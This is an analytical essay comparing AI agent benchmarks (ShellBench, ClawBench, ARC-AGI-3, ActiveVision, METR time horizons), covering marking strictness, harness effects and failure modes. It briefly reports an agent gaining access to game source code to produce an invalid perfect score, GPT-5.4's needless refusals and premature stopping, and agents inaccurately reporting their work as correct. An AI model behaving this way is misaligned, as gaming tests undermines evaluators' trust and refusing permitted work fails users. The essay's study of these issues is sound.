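| Failed in some other way | 48 |

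The official success rate is therefore 28.6%, although the agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of the 531 attempts (98%). Most of the failed attempts would have gotten Zainab the same dinner as the successful ones.

The wording of the request may be part of the reason. The request was for the files behind the decision, but the marking scheme requires five particular ones: the group chat, the calendar entry for Zainab's journey, the past receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A careful person might well name three and think that was enough. Still, the agents had clear instructions to name their files, and the omission would matter in other work. For example, someone approving a payment needs to know which invoice the amount came from.

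### What the 62.5% counts

FrontierMath gives credit for a correct final answer, even if the model explains it badly. A typical ShellBench task has seven or eight criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent that met each criterion 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with eight criteria only 61% of the time (0.94^8). Astra's scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable. If the judge had graded only the final answer on the dinner task, as FrontierMath does, the average across all twelve models would have been about as high as Astra's score on research problems.

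The dinner task is an extreme case, so it can't show how much strict marking matters in general. Koc and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same attempts with fewer criteria. They first removed those that require the answer to name its sources, and then also those about outdated information:

| Model | All criteria | Without source criteria | Without source or outdated-information criteria |
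|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 31.9% | 38.4% |

The middle column is the best guide for a user who just wants the chore done. Some of the criteria about outdated information only require the agent to point out that a record is old, but others cover real mistakes, such as planning a day around last month's train times. Under the middle column's rules, Astra fails about three chores in ten instead of nearly four. More reasoning would help only a little, since Astra scores 60.1% on the full criteria at the lowest effort level and 64.3% at the highest.

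More lenient marking raises individual models' scores by 8.5 to 23.5 points but barely changes their order. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the strictest and most lenient scores is 0.99. Strictness therefore matters little for choosing between models, but deciding whether any of them is good enough requires first settling how strict the marking should be.

Press coverage has also muddled the results for repeated attempts. Over the same three attempts at each task, Astra solved 75% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 49% every time (pass^3), and its success rate hardly varied between the three rounds. Rubio-Licht instead writes that Astra had 75% accuracy in one test and that this dropped to 49% when the test was repeated twice more, as if the agent got worse with each repetition.

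Some of the gap between 75% and 49% may come from inconsistent marking by the judge. When Koc and colleagues had it mark 40 unchanged submissions several times, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Astra's work may therefore sometimes have been equally good across attempts even when its result changed.

### Information that agents find but leave out

According to Rubio-Licht, omissions caused 51% of failures, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already gathered the relevant information. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent had the information it needed but didn't pass it on.

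Neither figure appears in the ShellBench paper, but the rescored results offer a partial check. Removing only the source criteria raises the twelve models' average pass rate from 44.3% to 55.7%, which turns about a fifth of the failures into passes. In these attempts, the agents had met every other requirement and only left out file names. Answers can also fail other criteria by omitting something. In one task, 79.5% of submissions did not ensure that someone would collect a child from school, and an answer that never mentions the pickup counts as a failure. A total of about half is therefore plausible.

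If omissions are this common, better reasoning may not be the most useful remedy. On the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed on file names alone in eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only one of nine in OpenClaw. The model was the same, so something in the harness made the difference. Koc and colleagues can't say what, because the harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and the way they run. A firm could try having the agent go through a checklist before it finishes, although ShellBench didn't test that.

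A user who asked for a file name can easily see that it is missing, but a missing school pickup is much harder to notice because the user was relying on the agent to remember it.

### Safety failures

Agents broke at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of attempts. Some of these failures would have cost money, as on a task about freight charges where 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others were omissions, like the forgotten school pickup. The researchers judge that an agent can fail six of the ten most frequently failed safety criteria in the tasks they plan to release just by staying silent. In a further 711 attempts, the agent left no files and was marked as failing every criterion of its task, including any safety criteria, although it had probably done no harm.

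Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed on safety. For Astra, the figure was 6.5%.

Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions and agreed with 89.9% of them. Of the safety verdicts in the sample, they confirmed only ten of 17 failures and overturned three of 84 passes. Because passes are far more common, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the sample is typical, people would have failed about 7% of individual safety criteria, compared with the judge's 6%. The overall safety figure may therefore be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

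GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, is also one of the twelve models tested. The published checks don't show whether it grades its own work more leniently than other models' work, which matters because it is only 1.1 points behind first place.

Models that passed more tasks tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, partly because a safety failure also counts as failing the task. The clearest exception is Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked fourth for task success but failed on safety in 20.6% of attempts, more than twice as often as Astra. Excluding attempts that left no files lowers its rate to 15.8%, still well above Astra's 9.1%.

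### The order of the models

If one general ability determined all benchmark scores, ShellBench should rank models in much the same order as a general capability index. Koc and colleagues did not compare the two rankings. A proper rank correlation would need index scores for the same versions of the twelve models ShellBench tested.

Price is a rough proxy for a model's strength, since developers charge more for the models they consider stronger. On ShellBench, OpenAI's models rank in the same order as their list prices (Astra, Sol, Luna), and so do Anthropic's (Fable, Opus, Sonnet). DeepSeek's models are the exception. Its cheaper V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% of attempts, while its more expensive V4 Pro passed only 21.1%. Across the eleven models with public prices, the rank correlation between estimated cost per attempt and success rate is about 0.75.

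Among the top-scoring agents, price is a poor guide to success rate. An attempt costs about $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with Sol. Over 100 chores, Astra would cost about $91 more and complete about one more chore.

Models that score about the same on a harder benchmark can also differ widely on everyday chores. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had almost the same score on the programming test DeepSWE, but on ShellBench they scored 62.5%, 47.0% and 39.7%. This comparison covers only three models, and the two tests used different harnesses, so it can't show how often models with similar programming scores differ this much.

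The choice of harness matters more among the strongest models. Across the eleven models that ran in every harness, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in success rates and the harness for less than half a percent. Among the best five, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's rose to 16.5%. A buyer comparing two leading assistants should therefore test each one in the harness it will run in.

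### Whether the chores are simple

Nobody has published a human success rate for ShellBench, so it is unclear whether its chores count as simple. Four people reviewed each task to judge whether it was realistic and fair, but they didn't do the task under the same conditions as the agents.

Each step of the dinner task is simple. Most adults can see, for example, that an email from today overrides a web page saved in May. The whole task is more laborious, because just looking through the folder would take half an hour at ten seconds a file. The real Zainab would already know most of what is in it, but an agent would not. A person who had never met Zainab might also forget to mention the vouchers.

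ShellBench is probably harder than the average request as well. Koc says most tasks include a complication, such as conflicting records, similar-looking accounts or malicious instructions. The developers also ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the draft tasks and considered difficulty when deciding which to accept. The topics come from real requests, but the developers wrote the files and the complications, so 62.5% is not an estimate of how often Astra would succeed on those requests.

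The comparison with FrontierMath shows that a nearly perfect score in mathematics can go with frequent failures in ordinary clerical work, even with more lenient marking. It doesn't establish that Astra fails at a third of the things any adult can do. To find out how many of Astra's failures people would avoid, researchers would have to give people the same folders and have the same judge mark their work.

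*WildClawBench*, a set of 60 tasks for agents in the OpenClaw assistant, gives similar results. The best score on it has risen from 62.2% to 67.2%. However, some of its tasks, such as writing scripts for undocumented code, are not simple.

### ClawBench and live websites

ShellBench's agents work with files and imitation apps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, sent agents to 144 real websites to do 153 chores, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. (OpenClaw's own ClawBench is a separate test.)

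A person first did each chore and marked the network request that would complete it. When an agent later sent that request, the software recorded it and blocked it so that no real orders were placed. Another model then compared the agent's work with the person's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Sonnet also judged the attempts, but it does not seem to have favoured its own. Human reviewers passed slightly more of the attempts by Sonnet (34.6%) and GPT-5.4 (8.5%) than it did.

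Someone completed every one of these chores in the same recording environment, which shows that people can do them and is better evidence of simplicity than ShellBench has. But the researchers recorded only one successful run per task and removed unsuitable tasks beforehand, so the 100% human success rate results from how they chose the tasks.

Websites that block automated visitors caused some of the failures. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that require a code sent by phone or an identity check, but kept ordinary defences against bots. 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports that all eight models failed the same 68 tasks. If blocking made all 68 impossible, excluding them would raise Sonnet's success rate to 60% (51 of 85) and GPT-5.4's to 12% (10 of 85). Blocking could therefore explain a large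 part of Sonnet's failures, but not most of GPT-5.4's.

GPT-5.4 often just stopped:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51 of 153 | 10 of 153 |
| Average tool calls per task | 61 | 13 |
| Median length of a run | 593 seconds | 196 seconds |

It ended the run itself on 85 of the tasks. Asked to order a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets, it filled a basket, reported that both items were correct, and never placed the order. Together with its needless refusals on ClawsBench, a different test with a similar name, this suggests that its problem is more that it stops early than that it can't use websites. Other models also stopped just before the end. Six of the eight commonly failed on the final confirmation page, where the agent only had to press the button.

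The results by category are thin evidence for 机器之心's conclusion that web agents have a patchwork of specialised skills rather than one general skill. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet on development tasks by 27.8% to 11.1%, but that is only five successes against two on 18 tasks.

All these models are now old, and few newer results are available. In June 2026, Steel's ClawBench leaderboard mostly listed models from the paper. ClawBench's own leaderboard for a second set of 130 tasks had only one entry in May, a model listed as Owl Alpha. It sent the right kind of final request on 63 tasks, but the contents were correct on only 24 of them. On the other 39, it would have submitted a wrong order or a faulty form, which can be worse for a user than stopping too early.

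Failed attempts also took more browser actions than successful ones. Sonnet's median was 120 when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 74 and 45. Harder tasks need more steps, but 机器之心 also describes agents that kept reloading the same CAPTCHA or filling in a form that the site had already rejected. Qwen 3.5 did better on an insurance form with about 40 screens. When the site rejected the date it had typed, the model tried another way of entering it and went on to submit the form.

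## Simple tasks that depend on feedback: ARC-AGI-3 and ActiveVision

Two benchmarks from 2026 focus on the skill that got Qwen 3.5 through its insurance form: acting or looking, noticing the result and adjusting. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out an unfamiliar video game without instructions. In ActiveVision, the benchmark from *An Exam for Active Observers*, a viewer must keep going back to an image to answer a question about it. Until the summer, even the best models did badly on both. By November, one had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody appears to have published ActiveVision results for models that recent.

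### How a game works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. People see the grid on a screen, while models receive it as text.

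ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game with the code name cd82, which goes roughly like this:

1. The player sees a container, paint and a small pattern in the top-left corner. Nobody explains what they are for.
2. The player tries one key, and the container rotates.
3. The player tries another key, and the container dips into the paint.
4. The player guesses that the pattern is a target, turns the container to the right angle and dips it to copy the pattern.
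5. If the copy is right, the next level begins. If not, the player has to revise the guess.

By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what each key does, but it never combined them, and it scored 0% on the game. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all its levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Scoring by the number of actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score is not a success rate. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent took (a) with a human baseline (h):

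level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Unfinished levels score 0. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level.

Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of ten actions:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
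| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 5 | Stopped at 50 | 0% | 5 |
| 6 | Not reached | 0% | 6 |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 21, or 19%, although the agent finished four of the six levels. An agent that finished every level of every game but always needed twice as many actions as people would score 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent fails to finish levels, takes too many actions, or both.

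The score also doesn't measure consistency. ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each model only once, so a result of 99.9% can't show whether the model would succeed at the same games again.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. It dropped or revised any game that didn't meet this standard.

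According to ARC Prize's counts, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. If a simple task is one that an ordinary adult completes nearly every time, r11l is the only one of the 25 games that clearly qualifies.

The 42% may understate what people can do. Participants had one attempt at each game, earned only $5 for solving it, and were free to move on. Across all the candidate games, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes out of the 20 allowed, which suggests that many people gave up before time ran out.

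In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. In at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the lowest action count, so the old baseline partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels can make up for one slightly slow level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

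The median covers only the people who completed the level. A model that scores 100% has therefore done about as well as the typical successful player on every level, which is much better than the typical participant. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

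ARC Prize reports its main scores on a set of 55 "semi-private" games, which it shows to models but doesn't publish. The highest scores rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

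The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each developer offers for its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison, on the same harness, is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement in two months.

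The last score in the table comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which dates it 17 November and lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as one entry. *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% but doesn't name the harness for any model, so a reader who compares the entries may repeat the mistake that The Next Web describes.

Other developers' best models also score near the maximum, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models score far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 3.26%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same as GPT-6 Astra on the programming test DeepSWE, so a buyer could not have predicted this difference from programming scores.

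Scores on static puzzles did not reliably predict scores on the interactive games either. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test by the same organisation, a model sees a few examples of a pattern and gives one answer. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on that test and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On the interactive games, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. Differences between harnesses may explain part of this reversal.

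Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning. This is strong evidence that it can learn from feedback when every action has an exact and immediate result. It is weaker evidence of how Astra would do at office work, because it failed more than a third of its attempts at ShellBench's chores. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

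### Two settings that tripled a score

Before each move, the Standard harness sends the model a record of earlier frames and the model's visible replies, but not the private reasoning behind those replies. In the version OpenAI examined, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI concluded that both rules held Sol back. At every move, the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes, without the plans behind those moves. As the game went on, it also could no longer see its early moves. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell and no notes, the record could hold no more than 42 frames. One level of a game code-named vc33 takes about 50 actions, so by the end of it a model could no longer see how the level had started.

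OpenAI then ran the same Sol model with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning carries the model's private reasoning over from one move to the next. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested Astra in September:

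| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed hardly any reasoning effort to do well when its memory was intact, and although more effort helped a great deal without that memory, the results never matched those with it. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter got better results and also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

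The lowest score in the table is for low effort, not for none. This could be chance, since each figure comes from one run. It may also be that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may become private, which the harness discards.

### What an agent can't afford to forget

Forgetting matters most when the agent has no way to recover what it has lost. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial jobs. The agent learns a fact, works through some routine steps, and then needs the fact to choose among ten options. In half of the jobs it can look the fact up again. Each cell below covers 200 jobs in which the agent saw the fact long before it needed it:

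| Model and harness | Correct, lookup possible | Correct, no lookup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full history | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, recent history only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recent history only | 200 | 0 |

Both models looked up the lost fact when they could. When they couldn't, Luna's success rate fell to 7.5%, which is no better than guessing. For example, an agent can reopen a menu to check a restaurant's prices, but it can't recover a booking code from a page that appears only once.

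Haiku scored zero because it declined to choose an option once it had lost the fact, while Luna almost always picked one anyway. A user would notice Haiku's failure at once but might not discover Luna's until something went wrong.

One remedy is to invite the model to write notes for later use. This raised Luna's success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. Luna's notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of the jobs, but it used the fact correctly in all of those.

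Cutting the history also cost about three to four times as much as keeping all of it, even though it used fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, and removing the start of a conversation loses most of that discount.

Lencevicius also took apart the difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Provider Adapter's score was 63 points higher than the Standard harness's. The Standard harness invites the model to take notes and the Provider Adapter doesn't, so there were three components to vary:

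| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Share of the 63 points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 0% (Standard) |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 100% (Provider Adapter) |

Summaries and notes together produced most of the improvement, even though the model had no access to its earlier reasoning. This suggests that the earlier reasoning matters less than having some record of what the agent has worked out. The evidence is limited because Lencevicius counted one run per game for each version. Other models may also depend more on their own reasoning.

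### Harnesses built for the public games

Several teams have built harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes one in which a coding agent writes a program to simulate the game, then checks the program against the moves it has already made. Before each new move, the harness tries to predict the next frame with the program. If the prediction is wrong, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and the agent corrects the program. The harness therefore makes acting, observing and adjusting a fixed procedure.

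With Kepler, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.97% on the public games and Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that, with Nvidia's own harness, Sol scored 85.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 50.2%. GPT-5.5, an older model, had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. Schema, another specialised harness, scored about as well as PRO-LONG, which stores the full history in a file and retrieves only the relevant parts. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, which builds on PRO-LONG, notes that Schema and a similar system used roughly four to six times as many billed tokens for those scores.

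Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence of learning from feedback than scores on hidden ones. Kepler's 100% score comes from replaying finished solutions. The replays contain 7,202 actions, but the agents took at least 13,688 while developing the solutions. An earlier perfect run was invalid because an agent had gained access to the games' source code. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on every public game by repeating moves that people made.

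Kepler's history also contains failures that had little to do with the model's reasoning. In three games, the agent had an improved solution ready to run, but a bug in the harness prevented it from starting. The text version of sp80 omitted an animation that showed how objects bounce. The agent failed the last level in 19 text-only sessions and solved it after Wu let it see the animation frames. But the agent had kept its notes from the earlier sessions, so the experiment can't show that the animation was necessary.

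### ARC Prize's case for a neutral harness

ARC Prize gives three main reasons for keeping the Standard harness. It allows direct comparison of models from different developers, since all get the same interface. It shows whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize expects of any future system with human-level general intelligence. And it keeps human ingenuity out of the result. Human participants arrive at the testing centre with no game-specific strategies or tools, so a harness full of expert advice would measure its designers' work.

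*ARC-AGI-3* supports the third reason with an experiment. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University built. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both ways. The researchers had developed the harness using three other games, and it evidently did not help with every new one.

This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games and are available to any customer. People taking the test can also remember why they made their last move, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the test harder for the model than for them. The argument about comparability is stronger, but even a shared interface can suit one developer's models better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize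 had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked useful features. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, which is sensible as long as readers know which harness produced each result.

The dispute also changes how to read earlier explanations of the models' failures. Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and attributed the failures to how the models learn. It found that the models noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or won a level without learning from it. On ka59, for example, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while misunderstanding what a click did, and the same misunderstanding ruined its attempt at the second level.

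The harness may have caused some of this, since a model that has no access to its earlier reasoning will find it harder to build on what it has learned. But when Opus failed to combine the two keys in cd82, it had made both discoveries only a few moves earlier, so the harness can't have deleted them from the record. The model also matters. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol. Changing Astra's harness, with maximum reasoning in both cases, added another 36 points.

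A failure in one harness therefore shows that the model can't do the task with that software, but not that it lacks the ability. Anyone claiming that it does should first check that the model could see the relevant information and still had access to what it had already worked out. The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who can't change the harness, because the order is wrong either way. A firm that can change the harness may find this cheaper than waiting for a better model, though it will have to test the agent again afterwards.

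### Why one look at an image isn't enough

ActiveVision, which researchers at the University of Southern California published in July 2026, has 17 kinds of visual task with five images each, or 85 items in all. In some tasks, the viewer counts things scattered over an image, such as separate fields in an aerial photograph. In others, the viewer follows a path, such as a rope through a tangle, or compares shapes in different places. A program first draws the underlying lines and shapes, so the correct answer is known. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture.

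The tasks are designed so that a viewer who describes the image once and then works only from the description should fail. For a simple drawing, a description like "three red circles above a blue square" is enough to answer most questions. But 20 dots in arbitrary positions have 40 coordinates and 190 pairwise relationships (20 × 19 / 2), which are too many to fit in a short sentence. The shapes and curves are also random, so they have no names.

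For a tangled rope, a description written beforehand would have to record every crossing correctly, which is as much work as tracing the rope.

This barrier is practical, not logical, because a long enough list of coordinates would contain the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the test will become easier as models get better at describing images. Unlike people, models convert the image into a fixed set of tokens at the start, but they can shift their attention among these tokens as they reason. The test measures whether they can do this well enough to get the right answer.

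### Nine correct answers out of 85

The models did extremely badly, even with their highest reasoning settings:

| | Correct out of 85 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% |
| People (average of three) | 81.7 | 96.1% |

Three participants are too few to estimate precisely how well adults in general would do. But the lowest human score was 80 out of 85, so the gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance. The participants also did well on every kind of task, averaging at least 4 out of 5. These tasks are therefore more clearly simple than most ARC-AGI-3 games, which most of that benchmark's participants failed to finish.

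The ranking of the models is much less certain. GPT-5.5 solved nine items and Fable 5 solved three. If the two models were equally good and had no solved items in common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. (They can have shared at most one, because there was only one kind of task on which both had any success.) Twelve correct answers are too few to show that models that reason better see worse, even though Fable 5 led most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time.

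More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.5 got 2.4% right with no reasoning and 10.6% with the most, at nearly 100 times the cost per item. It also got 2.4% right when given the question without the image.

The models counted too few objects, and missed a larger share of them in more crowded images. On three tasks that required listing the points, regions or crossings along a line, most attempts went wrong within the first two steps, and none was completely right. When asked to find differences between two panels, models often answered that there were none. The models usually failed to follow the line or compare the panels properly from the start, rather than slipping near the end of a long task.

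### Agents that write their own vision code

Three agents could also write and run programs to analyse the images. A program can, for instance, colour every connected region and count them:

| Agent | Without code | With code | Path tasks solved with code | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 10.6% | 37.6% | 1 of 25 | $2.74 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 25 | $4.23 |
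| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 3.5% | 50.6% | 10 of 25 | $7.63 |

Fable 5 got three answers right without tools and 43 as an agent, overtaking GPT-5.5. The first score would have been a very poor predictor of the second. Code helped most with comparing shapes, because a program can cut out a shape and measure it, and least with following paths. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per image on average, while people took about half a minute.

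The agents often checked their work but couldn't see what was wrong with it, so the feedback didn't help them. In a hedge maze, for example, a program classified a shadowed hedge as open ground and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the resulting picture, said that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

### Why the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed first

In ARC-AGI-3, the model receives every cell of the grid as exact text, so it doesn't have to recognise a shadow or separate one rope from another. Much of what held models back was forgetting what they had already seen or worked out, and developers could fix that in software. In ActiveVision, the model often fails to get the information out of the image, and better memory wouldn't fix those failures. This fits Moravec's view that perception is harder for machines than reasoning.

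Astra also did far better than Sol with the Standard harness, so memory wasn't the only thing that improved. Practice may have contributed. Humans and AIs had started about a million public games by spring, and a program can check whether a level is won. ARC Prize suspects that developers had already trained their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. It made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to make such training less useful, but the training may still have helped.

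ActiveVision's tasks would be just as easy to practise, because a program can generate endless images with known answers. This makes them a good test of Karpathy's theory against Moravec's, once a developer trains a model for them.

It is unclear whether the gap has already narrowed. The closest evidence is Guo and colleagues' test of everyday visual judgement. OpenAI's Sol models improved by 15 points on it in a single release, but even GPT-6 Astra was still well behind people. However, judging whether a car fits into a space is a different skill from following a rope, and Astra could be much better or worse at following a rope. Finding out would be cheap, since running GPT-5.5 in Codex on all 85 images cost $233.

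## Failure on short tasks as agents master longer ones

Even the best agent got about half of ActiveVision's images wrong, but agents can complete some long software jobs. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models and reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

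METR's data suggest that agents fail short tasks less often as the length of job they can complete half the time increases. One would expect an agent that completes half of its 27-hour jobs to be almost perfect at five-minute ones, but the data can't show whether it fails one short task in 100 or one in 1,000. Buyers therefore can't conclude from the increase that simple failures are disappearing.

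### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which METR calls a time horizon. It takes four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
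2. The agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic one:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success rates of 80% and 99% are odds of 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β) and the 99% horizon is h / 99^(1/β). If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes.

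METR calculates both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so it does not measure the 80% horizon separately. In a January list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent does better on tasks it rarely solves.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In a March research note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Neither number is precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder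 tasks.

### Failures on the shortest tasks

According to METR's March note, models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, just as they occasionally fail easy questions. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it slightly overestimates how often models succeed on them.

To see how much these failures matter, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had been made worse. A few failures on short tasks make the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower, which lowers it at the short end and raises it at the long end. Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks had therefore inflated its 50% horizon. The same change hardly affected other models' 50% horizons, probably because they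 were further from the limit of METR's tasks.

The curve also describes short tasks poorly in the altered data. The agent never fails on tasks under 15 minutes, but a logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 2 hours predicts that it fails about 3% of the time at 15 minutes and reaches 99% success only on tasks as short as 4 to 6 minutes.

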